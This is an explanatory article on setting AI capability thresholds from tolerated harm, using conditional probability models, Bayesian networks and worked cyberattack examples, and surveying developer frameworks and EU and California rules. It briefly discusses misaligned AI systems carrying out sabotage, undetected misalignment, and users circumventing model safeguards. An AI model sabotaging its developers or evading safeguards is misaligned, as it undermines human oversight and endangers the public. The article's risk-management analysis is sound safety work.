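# Setting AI capability thresholds with elicited conditional risk models

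## Capability thresholds and the probabilities behind them

Companies that train the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish policies on how they will handle the dangers those systems may pose. Most of these policies rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of some measured ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, at which the company promises to add safeguards, restrict access or stop work. So far the companies have mostly chosen these levels by judgement. An alternative is to start with the amount of harm people will tolerate, ask specialists how probable each step towards that harm would be at different levels of capability, combine their answers in a probability model, and find the level at which the risk becomes too large. Nuclear engineers and ecologists have used related models for decades, but AI researchers took them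 up only recently.

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI system shows a given capability, then stated safeguards or restrictions will apply. Holden Karnofsky gave these promises their usual name in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In one of his examples, a developer whose model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what should happen if it does. The developer also takes on the burden of the safeguards only when there is a reason to have them.

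Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, followed this pattern. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy paired capability levels with the protections each would need, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Other developers wrote similar frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on them.

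### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A commitment can take effect at a level of capability or at a level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which set the largest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that a company or regulator will tolerate. Older industries have many risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

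For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Applying this limit requires estimates of baseline risk and uplift. Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system. Uplift is the increase over baseline in an attacker's success, speed or number of attempts that the system causes.

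The case for risk thresholds is that people care about harm, and capability is only a proxy for it. A company that has fixed a tolerable level of risk in advance will find it harder to justify a higher one when a product is ready for release. It can also spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers and avoid committing to safeguards that may turn out to be wrong. But the risk is hard to estimate. A general-purpose system has countless uses, there is little historical data, and a company that must stay under a numerical limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Someone must also weigh harms against benefits, and deciding who should do so is a question of legitimacy as much as of method.

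Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. A risk model links the two kinds of threshold by laying out how a capability could lead to harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each step. Koessler and colleagues want its output to inform the choice of capability threshold but not dictate it. Companies would still have an incentive to skew the estimates, but they can make them before any particular model is waiting for release, which gives outsiders time to check them.

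Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. Training computation is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

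### How three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, as current. The policy contains four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. One covers systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Another covers systems that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts now needed to develop novel weapons of this kind. A third covers misaligned systems, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies once people rely heavily on a system with wide access to sensitive assets, so that the system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe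 more likely.

The remaining threshold, for automated research and development, has the most exact wording of the four. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Dramatic acceleration means that the company observes or expects aggregate capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies effective computing scale by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

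Anthropic has also changed the "then" part of its commitments. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), it has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful may set the pace. Some firm conditional commitments remain, but with a second condition. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained.

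OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a capability as High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. The framework also defines both levels specifically for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if, with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, notes that High cyber capability triggers security controls and safeguards against misuse,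 while OpenAI had yet to specify the responses to Critical.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical wording to a model called Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the extra monitoring that OpenAI required from then on whenever Astra ran with tools. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The August rule amounts to acting when the probability of having crossed the threshold is no longer negligible, with no figure for "negligible". The framework is still changing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated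 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a way to codify its new practices.

Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe ...". In risk analysis, expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, so the threshold already refers to a risk. It doesn't specify how much additional expected harm is enough.

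### Vague words, sharp cut-offs and a few numbers

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, compares the main developers' cyber thresholds. It found that companies consider much the same capabilities, such as discovering unknown flaws or automating a complete attack, but interpret them differently. Microsoft's thresholds include help for low-skilled attackers, while Amazon's concerns an attacker of moderate skill, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Two companies could therefore test the same model, get the same results and disagree about whether it crosses a threshold.

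Much of the trouble comes from qualifiers such as "meaningful", "material", "significant" and "reasonably", which developers use without quantifying them. Jackson and colleagues warn that such definitions can drift as capabilities grow. They add that some thresholds leave the scope of the test unclear. A model that cannot automate an attack for a novice may do so for an expert, so a company that tests only with novices will underestimate the danger. They also think that several companies focus too much on spectacular new attacks, such as the complete compromise of a fully patched corporate network, and so risk missing gradual improvements in ordinary attacks.

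Baselines are often missing or badly chosen. Amazon, for example, measures uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Those tools now include other AI models, so the baseline rises whenever someone releases a better one. Jackson and colleagues worry that a long series of small steps, each acceptable compared with the last, could bring the industry to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. A fixed reference year avoids this problem, and Anthropic has since adopted one for novel weapons. It compares what a team could do with the model to what the team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Notes to the same threshold give rough sizes for its other terms. The scarce specialists number in the hundreds, the team has millions of dollars, and the harm is comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The threshold does not specify how likely the team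 must be to succeed.

Jackson and colleagues did find some figures. Magic, a small developer of coding models, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost for an expert attacker to discover an unknown flaw or break critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find. xAI defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework would have rated a model high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, measured by time saved. OpenAI later dropped this test, and Jackson and colleagues could not learn why.

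None of these numbers is a probability of harm. Magic's tenfold and OpenAI's twofold measure uplift, and whether a tenfold fall in costs is alarming depends on how many attackers the present cost deters. xAI's figure gives the severity of an event but not its likelihood. The thresholds are also yes/no cut-offs, so a model counts as dangerous just above the line and safe just below it. Jackson and colleagues consider this a basic defect, since risk managers elsewhere reason in probabilities. But a commitment such as a pause has to take effect at a definite point. Probabilities can justify where that point is set and express how sure anyone is that a model has passed it.

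Both difficulties arise with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, even though the cut-off is a number. The company's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the unredacted version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. A broader METR study estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That interval extends well above and below 2. The public cannot narrow it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

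Informed readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took METR's findings and Anthropic's wording to mean that it already had. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by mid-July. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A day later it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

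METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also finds it plausible that they had crossed the capability threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold serves as an early warning. But the policy attaches no probability of harm to the factor of 2, so an outsider cannot tell how early the warning is, or whether 1.5 or 3 would have been a better figure.

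Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and revised it in April and again in July. In 2024 it replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from a threshold, saying that fixed tests may miss new risks or prove overcautious. This made the policy more flexible and more subjective to apply. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting that confidently ruling out its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

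### What European and Californian rules require

Two sets of rules now call for developers to produce something like a risk model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 3.3 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to model each systemic risk they have identified, using methods that are at least state of the art. They must start from the risk scenarios they have already developed and take account of the evidence they have gathered, including model evaluation results. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

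The Code lets signatories choose their own modelling method. The risk estimate may be a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and it may be quantitative or qualitative, so a rating of "low" counts. Signatories also set their own criteria for which risks are acceptable. The tiers they define for these criteria must refer to capabilities but need not refer to risk estimates. A company can therefore satisfy the Code with a capability threshold chosen by intuition, if it documents and justifies that threshold.

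California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards based on those assessments. The law prescribes no method of risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues read it as obliging developers to specify measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards, which is stricter than the text's requirement that developers describe their approach.

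Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The statute gives no number for likelihood and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It therefore specifies only the severity half of a risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues define the term.

### Conditional probabilities and a three-variable network

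Anthropic's latest report on its own risks, *Risk Report* (2026), shows how close current practice is to a probability calculation. Two of its main claims are that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists. The risk is the probability of the misalignment multiplied by the probability that the defences then fail. Calculating it requires numbers instead of verbal estimates, and an invented example will illustrate the few rules involved.

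Suppose a criminal group has chosen a regional electricity company and has one year to attack it. Three variables matter. C is the capability of the AI system the group uses, "high" if the system can solve a stated set of hacking exercises and "low" if it cannot. E is the event that the group obtains a working exploit for the company's software. H is the harm, a power cut of at least a day. The group may also cause a power cut without an exploit, for instance by tricking an employee into handing over a password.

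The conditional probability P(H | E) is the probability of H given that E happens. It equals P(E and H) divided by P(E), or in other words the share of the cases with an exploit that also end in a power cut. Rearranging gives the product rule:

P(E and H) = P(E) × P(H | E)

The rule still holds if every term has an added condition, such as the capability level. For example, if the probability of an exploit at high capability is 0.50, and the probability of a power cut given high capability and an exploit is 0.20, then the probability of both at high capability is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10.

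To get the total probability of a power cut, add the cases with and without an exploit. This is the law of total probability:

P(H | C) = P(E | C) × P(H | E, C) + P(not E | C) × P(H | not E, C)

The last column of the table gives the result for each level.

| Capability (C) | Exploit obtained | Power cut, if exploit | Power cut, if no exploit | Power cut overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
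| High | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

At low capability the sum is 0.20 × 0.12 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.04. At high capability it is 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.12, three times as much.

At high capability, the probability of an exploit together with a power cut is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, the probability of an exploit times the probability of a power cut given an exploit. Multiplying the overall probabilities instead would give 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.06, which is wrong because that method works only for independent events, where learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Here, learning of an exploit raises the probability of a power cut from 0.12 to 0.20.

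The three variables and their probabilities make up a small Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop, with a probability distribution for each variable given those that point to it. Jackson and colleagues propose such networks as a basis for cyber thresholds, using phishing as their worked example, because the networks can combine test results with expert opinion and be updated as new evidence arrives. In the power-cut example, arrows run from C to E, from C to H and from E to H. Each arrow runs from a parent to a child, so H has two parents. The four probabilities of a power cut in the middle columns of the table form H's conditional probability table, which lists the child's probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. With k yes/no parents there are 2^k combinations, so five parents require 32 separate judgements.

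To find the probability of any complete story, multiply along the arrows:

P(C, E, H) = P(C) × P(E | C) × P(H | C, E)

The new term, P(C), expresses uncertainty about the AI system itself. Suppose that evaluators have tested a model imperfectly and give it a 25 per cent chance of being at the high level. The probability of a power cut is then 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.06. Setting a threshold involves comparing the risk at one level with the risk at another, which does not require P(C). The term matters when deciding whether a particular model has passed the threshold, as with Astra and Anthropic's factor of 2.

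The same numbers can be used to estimate the probability of high capability after a power cut. Half of the 0.06 probability of a power cut comes from the high-capability case (0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03), so an investigator who knows only that a power cut has happened should raise the probability of high capability from 25 to 50 per cent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, from which Bayesian networks take their name. The rule can also be used to check whether an expert's estimates are consistent, because P(H | C), P(C) and P(H) together determine P(C | H). An expert who has stated the first three may give a different value for the fourth when asked.

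Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. If the modeller deleted the arrow from C to H, they would be assuming that AI capability affects the power cut only by making an exploit easier to obtain. H would then depend only on whether the group has the exploit, so it would need two probabilities instead of four. If the low-capability values, 0.12 and 0.02, were used at both capability levels, the risk at high capability would be 0.50 × 0.12 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.07 instead of 0.12.

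## Deriving a capability threshold from a tolerated level of harm

The power-cut network gave a probability of harm at two capability levels. To derive a threshold, a modeller estimates that probability over a range of levels and finds the level at which it exceeds the largest probability people will tolerate. US nuclear regulators derive some safety requirements from risk limits in a similar way. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI companies, by contrast, mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or defenders may have improved.

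### Choosing the harm, the period and the limit

A limit of "1 per cent" means little without a specified harm, period and set of causes. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the probability over ten years is nearly 10 per cent. Koessler and colleagues suggest a 12-month period for AI because it fits the business cycle, but warn that this could exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit that covers fewer scenarios should be lower. For rocket launches, US regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the old total of 90.

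How high to set the limit is a value judgement, and most regulators seem to have copied the figures of other industries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people vary much more, from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that regulators should set the limits for AI through a democratic process. Until they do, developers should publish their own, since a company that chooses its safeguards has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it states one.

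### The risk curve

The risk curve, R(c), is the estimated probability of harm at capability level c. If T is the risk threshold, the highest level that a developer can allow without extra safeguards is:

c* = the highest level c at which R(c) ≤ T

The capability threshold is the first capability level at which risk exceeds T, the tolerated level. This applies even if risk falls again at a higher capability level.

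In an invented example with five levels, criminals try to black out a region in two steps, first breaking into an electricity company's network and then using that access to cut the supply. At level 0 the AI system gives them no useful help, so the risk is the baseline. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, the probability of success at the first step, and the probability of success at the second step given success at the first. Multiplying the three gives the average number of successful attacks a year, r(c).

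| Level | Attempts a year | Step 1 succeeds | Step 2 succeeds, given step 1 | Successes a year, r(c) | Annual risk, R(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10% | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 3% | 0.0072 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 20% | 6% | 0.036 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 35% | 12% | 0.168 | 15% |
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 20% | 0.6 | 45% |

The last column gives the probability of at least one success in a year:

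R(c) = 1 − exp(−r(c))

If attempts are independent and occur at random around the stated average, the number of successes in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−r), where r is the expected number of successes a year. At low rates this probability is close to r, so 0.036 successes a year gives a risk of 3.5 per cent. At level 4, 0.6 successes a year gives a risk of 45 per cent rather than 60, because some years have more than one success.

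With a limit of 1 per cent a year, levels 0 and 1 pass and level 2 fails, so the capability threshold is level 2. The rate rises fivefold between levels 1 and 2. If it grows exponentially, the risk passes 1 per cent only about a fifth of the way from level 1 to level 2, so a model between the two levels should count as level 2.

Because this curve is steep, the threshold is not very sensitive to the limit. Raising the limit tenfold, to 10 per cent, moves the threshold up by only one level, to level 3. Lowering it tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, rules out even level 0.

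The levels have to correspond to something testers can measure. The probabilities in the risk model are conditioned on a key risk indicator, which is a measurable result such as a benchmark score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for instructing evaluators to measure a model's accuracy on public biology benchmarks without specifying what accuracy would be concerning, a figure that a derived threshold supplies.

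The example treats every blackout as equally bad. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the damage from each successful attack, since AI may make attacks larger as well as more frequent. Multiplying that damage by r(c) gives an expected loss in dollars a year, which can have its own limit. But a limit on expected loss treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion the same as a certain loss of $10 million. For accidents that kill people, regulators more often set several limits, each pairing a number of deaths with a probability.

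### How strong the safeguards must be

Suppose that safeguards stop a share s of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The rate of success falls to r(c) × (1 − s), and the condition becomes:

1 − exp(−r(c) × (1 − s)) ≤ T

Solving for s gives the weakest safeguards that keep the risk within the limit:

s = 1 − (−ln(1 − T)) / r(c)

For a limit T of 1 per cent, the highest tolerable expected number of successes a year is −ln(1 − T), or 0.01005. At level 2 the safeguards must therefore stop 1 − 0.01005/0.036, or about 72 per cent, of otherwise successful attempts. They must stop 94 per cent at level 3 and 98 per cent at level 4. If the calculation gives a negative result, the level needs no extra safeguards. This gives the "then" part of the if-then commitment a number that testers can try to check. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach, using categories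 of expected harm with the response to each fixed in advance.

Campos and colleagues describe the same relationship in general terms, pairing each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Any two of the risk limit, the capability level and the safeguard strength determine the third. In their invented example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must have a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. Developers can decide how much protection they need before choosing how to provide it.

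Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the most severe risks, so developers often have to treat the strength of their safeguards as fixed and limit capability instead. In the blackout example, safeguards that stop 90 per cent of successes reduce the risk to 0.4 per cent at level 2 but only to 1.7 per cent at level 3, so a developer without stronger safeguards would have to keep capability below level 3.

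The share s refers to completed attacks, which are hard to observe. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring how easily users can get round a model's restrictions, for instance with a benchmark or a monthly count of successful attempts. But these figures must be converted into a share of completed attacks. If a filter blocks each harmful request with probability 0.94, and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.94^10, or 46 per cent, so the filter stops far fewer than 94 per cent of attacks.

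The formula also assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. If blocked attackers go back to working without AI, they will still succeed 0.004 times a year, the baseline rate. To keep the total at the tolerated 0.01005, AI can then add at most 0.01005 − 0.004 = 0.00605 successes a year. At level 2 it would add 0.032 without safeguards, so the safeguards must stop 81 per cent of the added successes instead of 72 per cent of all successes. This share of added successes rises to 96 per cent at level 3 and 99 per cent at level 4.

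*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting some thresholds without taking safeguards into account, because users could circumvent virtually all the safeguards available at the time or remove them by further training. In the formula, this means setting s to zero. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and the developer cannot withdraw. In the example, a developer following this rule would not release the weights of a level 2 model.

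### Allowing for uncertainty

The rates in the table are estimates. If the true rate were double the central estimate, the risk would be 1.4 per cent at level 1, which is over the limit, and 0.8 per cent at level 0, which is still within it. A developer who wants to stay within the limit even in this case would therefore have to lower the threshold from level 2 to level 1.

Raman and colleagues describe two tests for an AI system's uplift. A developer can require either the mean estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the limit. If the interval includes the limit, they recommend collecting more data before concluding that the system is safe.

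How much the choice matters depends on how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose the true rate has a lognormal distribution whose median is the central estimate, so that overestimates and underestimates by the same factor are equally likely. The table compares the two tests when the 95th percentile, which the true rate has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, is two or five times the central estimate.

| 95th percentile of the rate | Level 1 risk, mean | Level 1 risk, 95th percentile | Threshold using mean | Threshold using 95th percentile |
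|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × central estimate | 0.8% | 1.4% | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| 5 × central estimate | 1.1% | 3.5% | Level 1 | No level passes |

The mean rises with uncertainty because a true rate five times the central estimate raises the average more than a true rate one-fifth of the estimate lowers it. So even a developer who uses the mean should not just put central estimates into the formula. By the law of total probability, the mean is the overall probability of harm once uncertainty about the rate is included. A developer whose limit is on the probability of harm should therefore compare that limit with the mean. Using an upper percentile instead adds a margin of safety.

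An upper percentile is not always the stricter test, however. Suppose that the level 1 rate has a 96 per cent chance of being 0.0072 and a 4 per cent chance of being 50 times higher. The 95th percentile is still 0.0072, so level 1 passes, although the mean risk is 1.9 per cent. Banks have a similar problem with value-at-risk, the loss that they expect to exceed only, say, 5 per cent of the time. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that value-at-risk gives no information about how bad the worst 5 per cent of cases are. Expected shortfall measures this by averaging the loss over those cases. In the example above, the average risk over the worst 5 per cent of possibilities is 24 per cent.

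Cautious estimates can also compound unnoticed. Suppose that the number of attempts and the two success probabilities are independently uncertain, each with a 95th percentile at twice its central estimate. An analyst who uses the 95th percentile for all three gets a rate eight times the central estimate, which is about the 99.8th percentile of the combined rate. Touzet and colleagues note that other industries separate deliberately pessimistic analyses, which test whether a design survives specified accidents, from probabilistic analyses, which aim for realistic estimates. When setting a capability threshold, it is clearer to estimate each input realistically and add a safety margin once, at the end.

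The capability measurement is uncertain too. A model that tests at level 1 has a risk of 0.7 per cent if the result is right, but 3.5 per cent if the model is really at level 2. If the chance that the model is really at level 2 is more than about 10 per cent, the overall risk exceeds 1 per cent. OpenAI's rule for Astra did not include a figure of this kind.

The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin that accounts for weak testing, improvements to the model after testing, and ways around the safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that company frameworks often omit such margins. How large the margin should be depends on how bad people consider a false alarm compared with missing a real danger.

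### Limits on absolute risk and limits on added risk

So far the limit has applied to absolute risk, the total probability of a blackout from this kind of attack. A developer could instead limit added risk, often called marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the AI system and the risk in some baseline situation:

R(c) − R(baseline) ≤ A

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. In the example, with level 0 as the baseline, the added risk is 0.3 percentage points at level 1 and 3.1 points at level 2. A limit of 1 point on added risk therefore gives the same threshold as before. But if criminals without AI already had a 5 per cent chance of causing a blackout each year, no developer could meet an absolute limit of 1 per cent, however good its safeguards.

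For this reason Koessler and colleagues usually prefer limits on added risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks. For a new danger, such as an AI system escaping human control, the baseline is zero, so a limit on added risk is the same as a limit on total risk. They recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

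The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. European transport regulation has a rule, GAMAB (from its French initials), that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The rule works if the state of the art is safe, but in AI it would let the baseline risk rise with each release, a danger Jackson and colleagues warned of. If ten successive models each add 0.9 points to the risk and developers compare each model with the one before, all ten pass a 1-point limit while the total risk rises by 9 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) finds that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

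GovAI reports that some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Koessler and colleagues point out that if risk estimates also include the models that competitors are expected to release, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

A forum discussion, *marginal risk is bs*, gives a more extreme example in which three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The probability of a disaster is then 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2 per cent. Removing any one developer would lower it only to 96 per cent, so each adds about 3 percentage points. A limit of 5 points on each developer's added risk would allow all three to continue. Preventing this requires a limit on the total risk as well.

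### Dividing a limit among scenarios

A risk model covers one scenario or a few, whereas society cares about the total harm from all scenarios. Murray and colleagues propose four steps to connect the two. Modellers first work out how the scenario relates to the broader category of risk it represents. They then translate the general limit on harm into a limit for that scenario, calculate how strong safeguards must be to meet it, and compare this with the measured strength of the existing safeguards.

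The 1 per cent limit in the example could have come from such a calculation. Suppose that a regulator tolerates a 2 per cent annual risk of blackouts from all cyberattacks, and that modellers attribute half of this risk to the two-step attack. A 2 per cent risk corresponds to 0.0202 successes a year. Half of that is 0.0101, or a risk of about 1 per cent. If the two-step attack were allotted a third of the total instead, its limit would be 0.0067 successes a year. Level 1, at 0.0072, would then exceed the limit, and the threshold would drop by one level. A scenario's share of the risk may also change as more capable models make new kinds of attack possible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing scenarios favours historically common ones, so the regulator should reserve part of the overall limit for attacks that nobody has modelled.

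Campos and colleagues treat the overall limit as a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. A company that wants to improve its models' coding might allow more risk from cyberattacks and less from other sources. Experts would advise on the benefits of each capability. If the shares add up to no more than the overall limit, keeping each risk within its share keeps the total risk within the limit. This is true even if the scenarios are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

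Some industries also allow a higher risk in one place if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere makes up for it. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies tend to judge each risk separately in their frameworks, and often give no criteria for combining them. Cyberattacks, weapons and discrimination cause different kinds of harm, which are hard to put on a single scale. A limit for society as a whole must also be divided among developers. If five companies are each allowed to add 1 percentage point to the risk of the same disaster, together they could add almost 5.

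## Choosing the variables and links of the risk model

The blackout example started from a finished list of steps, in which criminals break into an electricity company's network and then cut the supply. In practice, someone has to decide which attacks to model, which variables describe them and which arrows connect those variables. Two proposals for AI do this differently. Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, start from particular attacks and follow each one step by step to the damage. Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley, start from the wording of a threshold and break it down into variables that someone could measure. Members of both groups then held a workshop with 22 experts and wrote up the results in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the two proposals and reports no consensus on which kind of structure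 suits which AI risk.

### From an attack to a list of variables

SaferAI's method has six steps. Modellers choose the scenarios, divide each one into variables, and estimate what their values would be without AI. They then pick test results to represent AI capability, ask experts how each variable would change with those results, and combine the answers into an overall risk estimate.

A scenario is a combination of an actor, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues took the actors from a five-level scale by the US research institute RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. They took the targets from official American and British lists of critical infrastructure, and the attack types from an analysis of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. This gave 560 combinations, too many to model, so they removed the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded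 military systems, and favoured attacks with a historical record. They also looked for attacks in which AI would help by supplying a missing skill, letting criminals do more at once, or making something new possible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built this way, with steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

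Each model has four factors: the number of actors who try the attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year. The blackout table merged the first two factors into "attempts a year". Murray and colleagues separate them because AI could affect them for different reasons. An easier attack may attract new criminals, while automation lets existing ones attack more often. Murray and colleagues also expect more criminals to try an attack that works more often, but they left out a direct link between the success probability and the number of actors.

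The baseline estimates draw on past frequencies, incident reports and case histories, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. His comments on all three pointed back towards the original figures. For instance, the team had raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines from 50 to 85 per cent, and he suggested 60. The test involved only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors, so it shows that a review can catch large mistakes but is weak evidence that the original figures were right.

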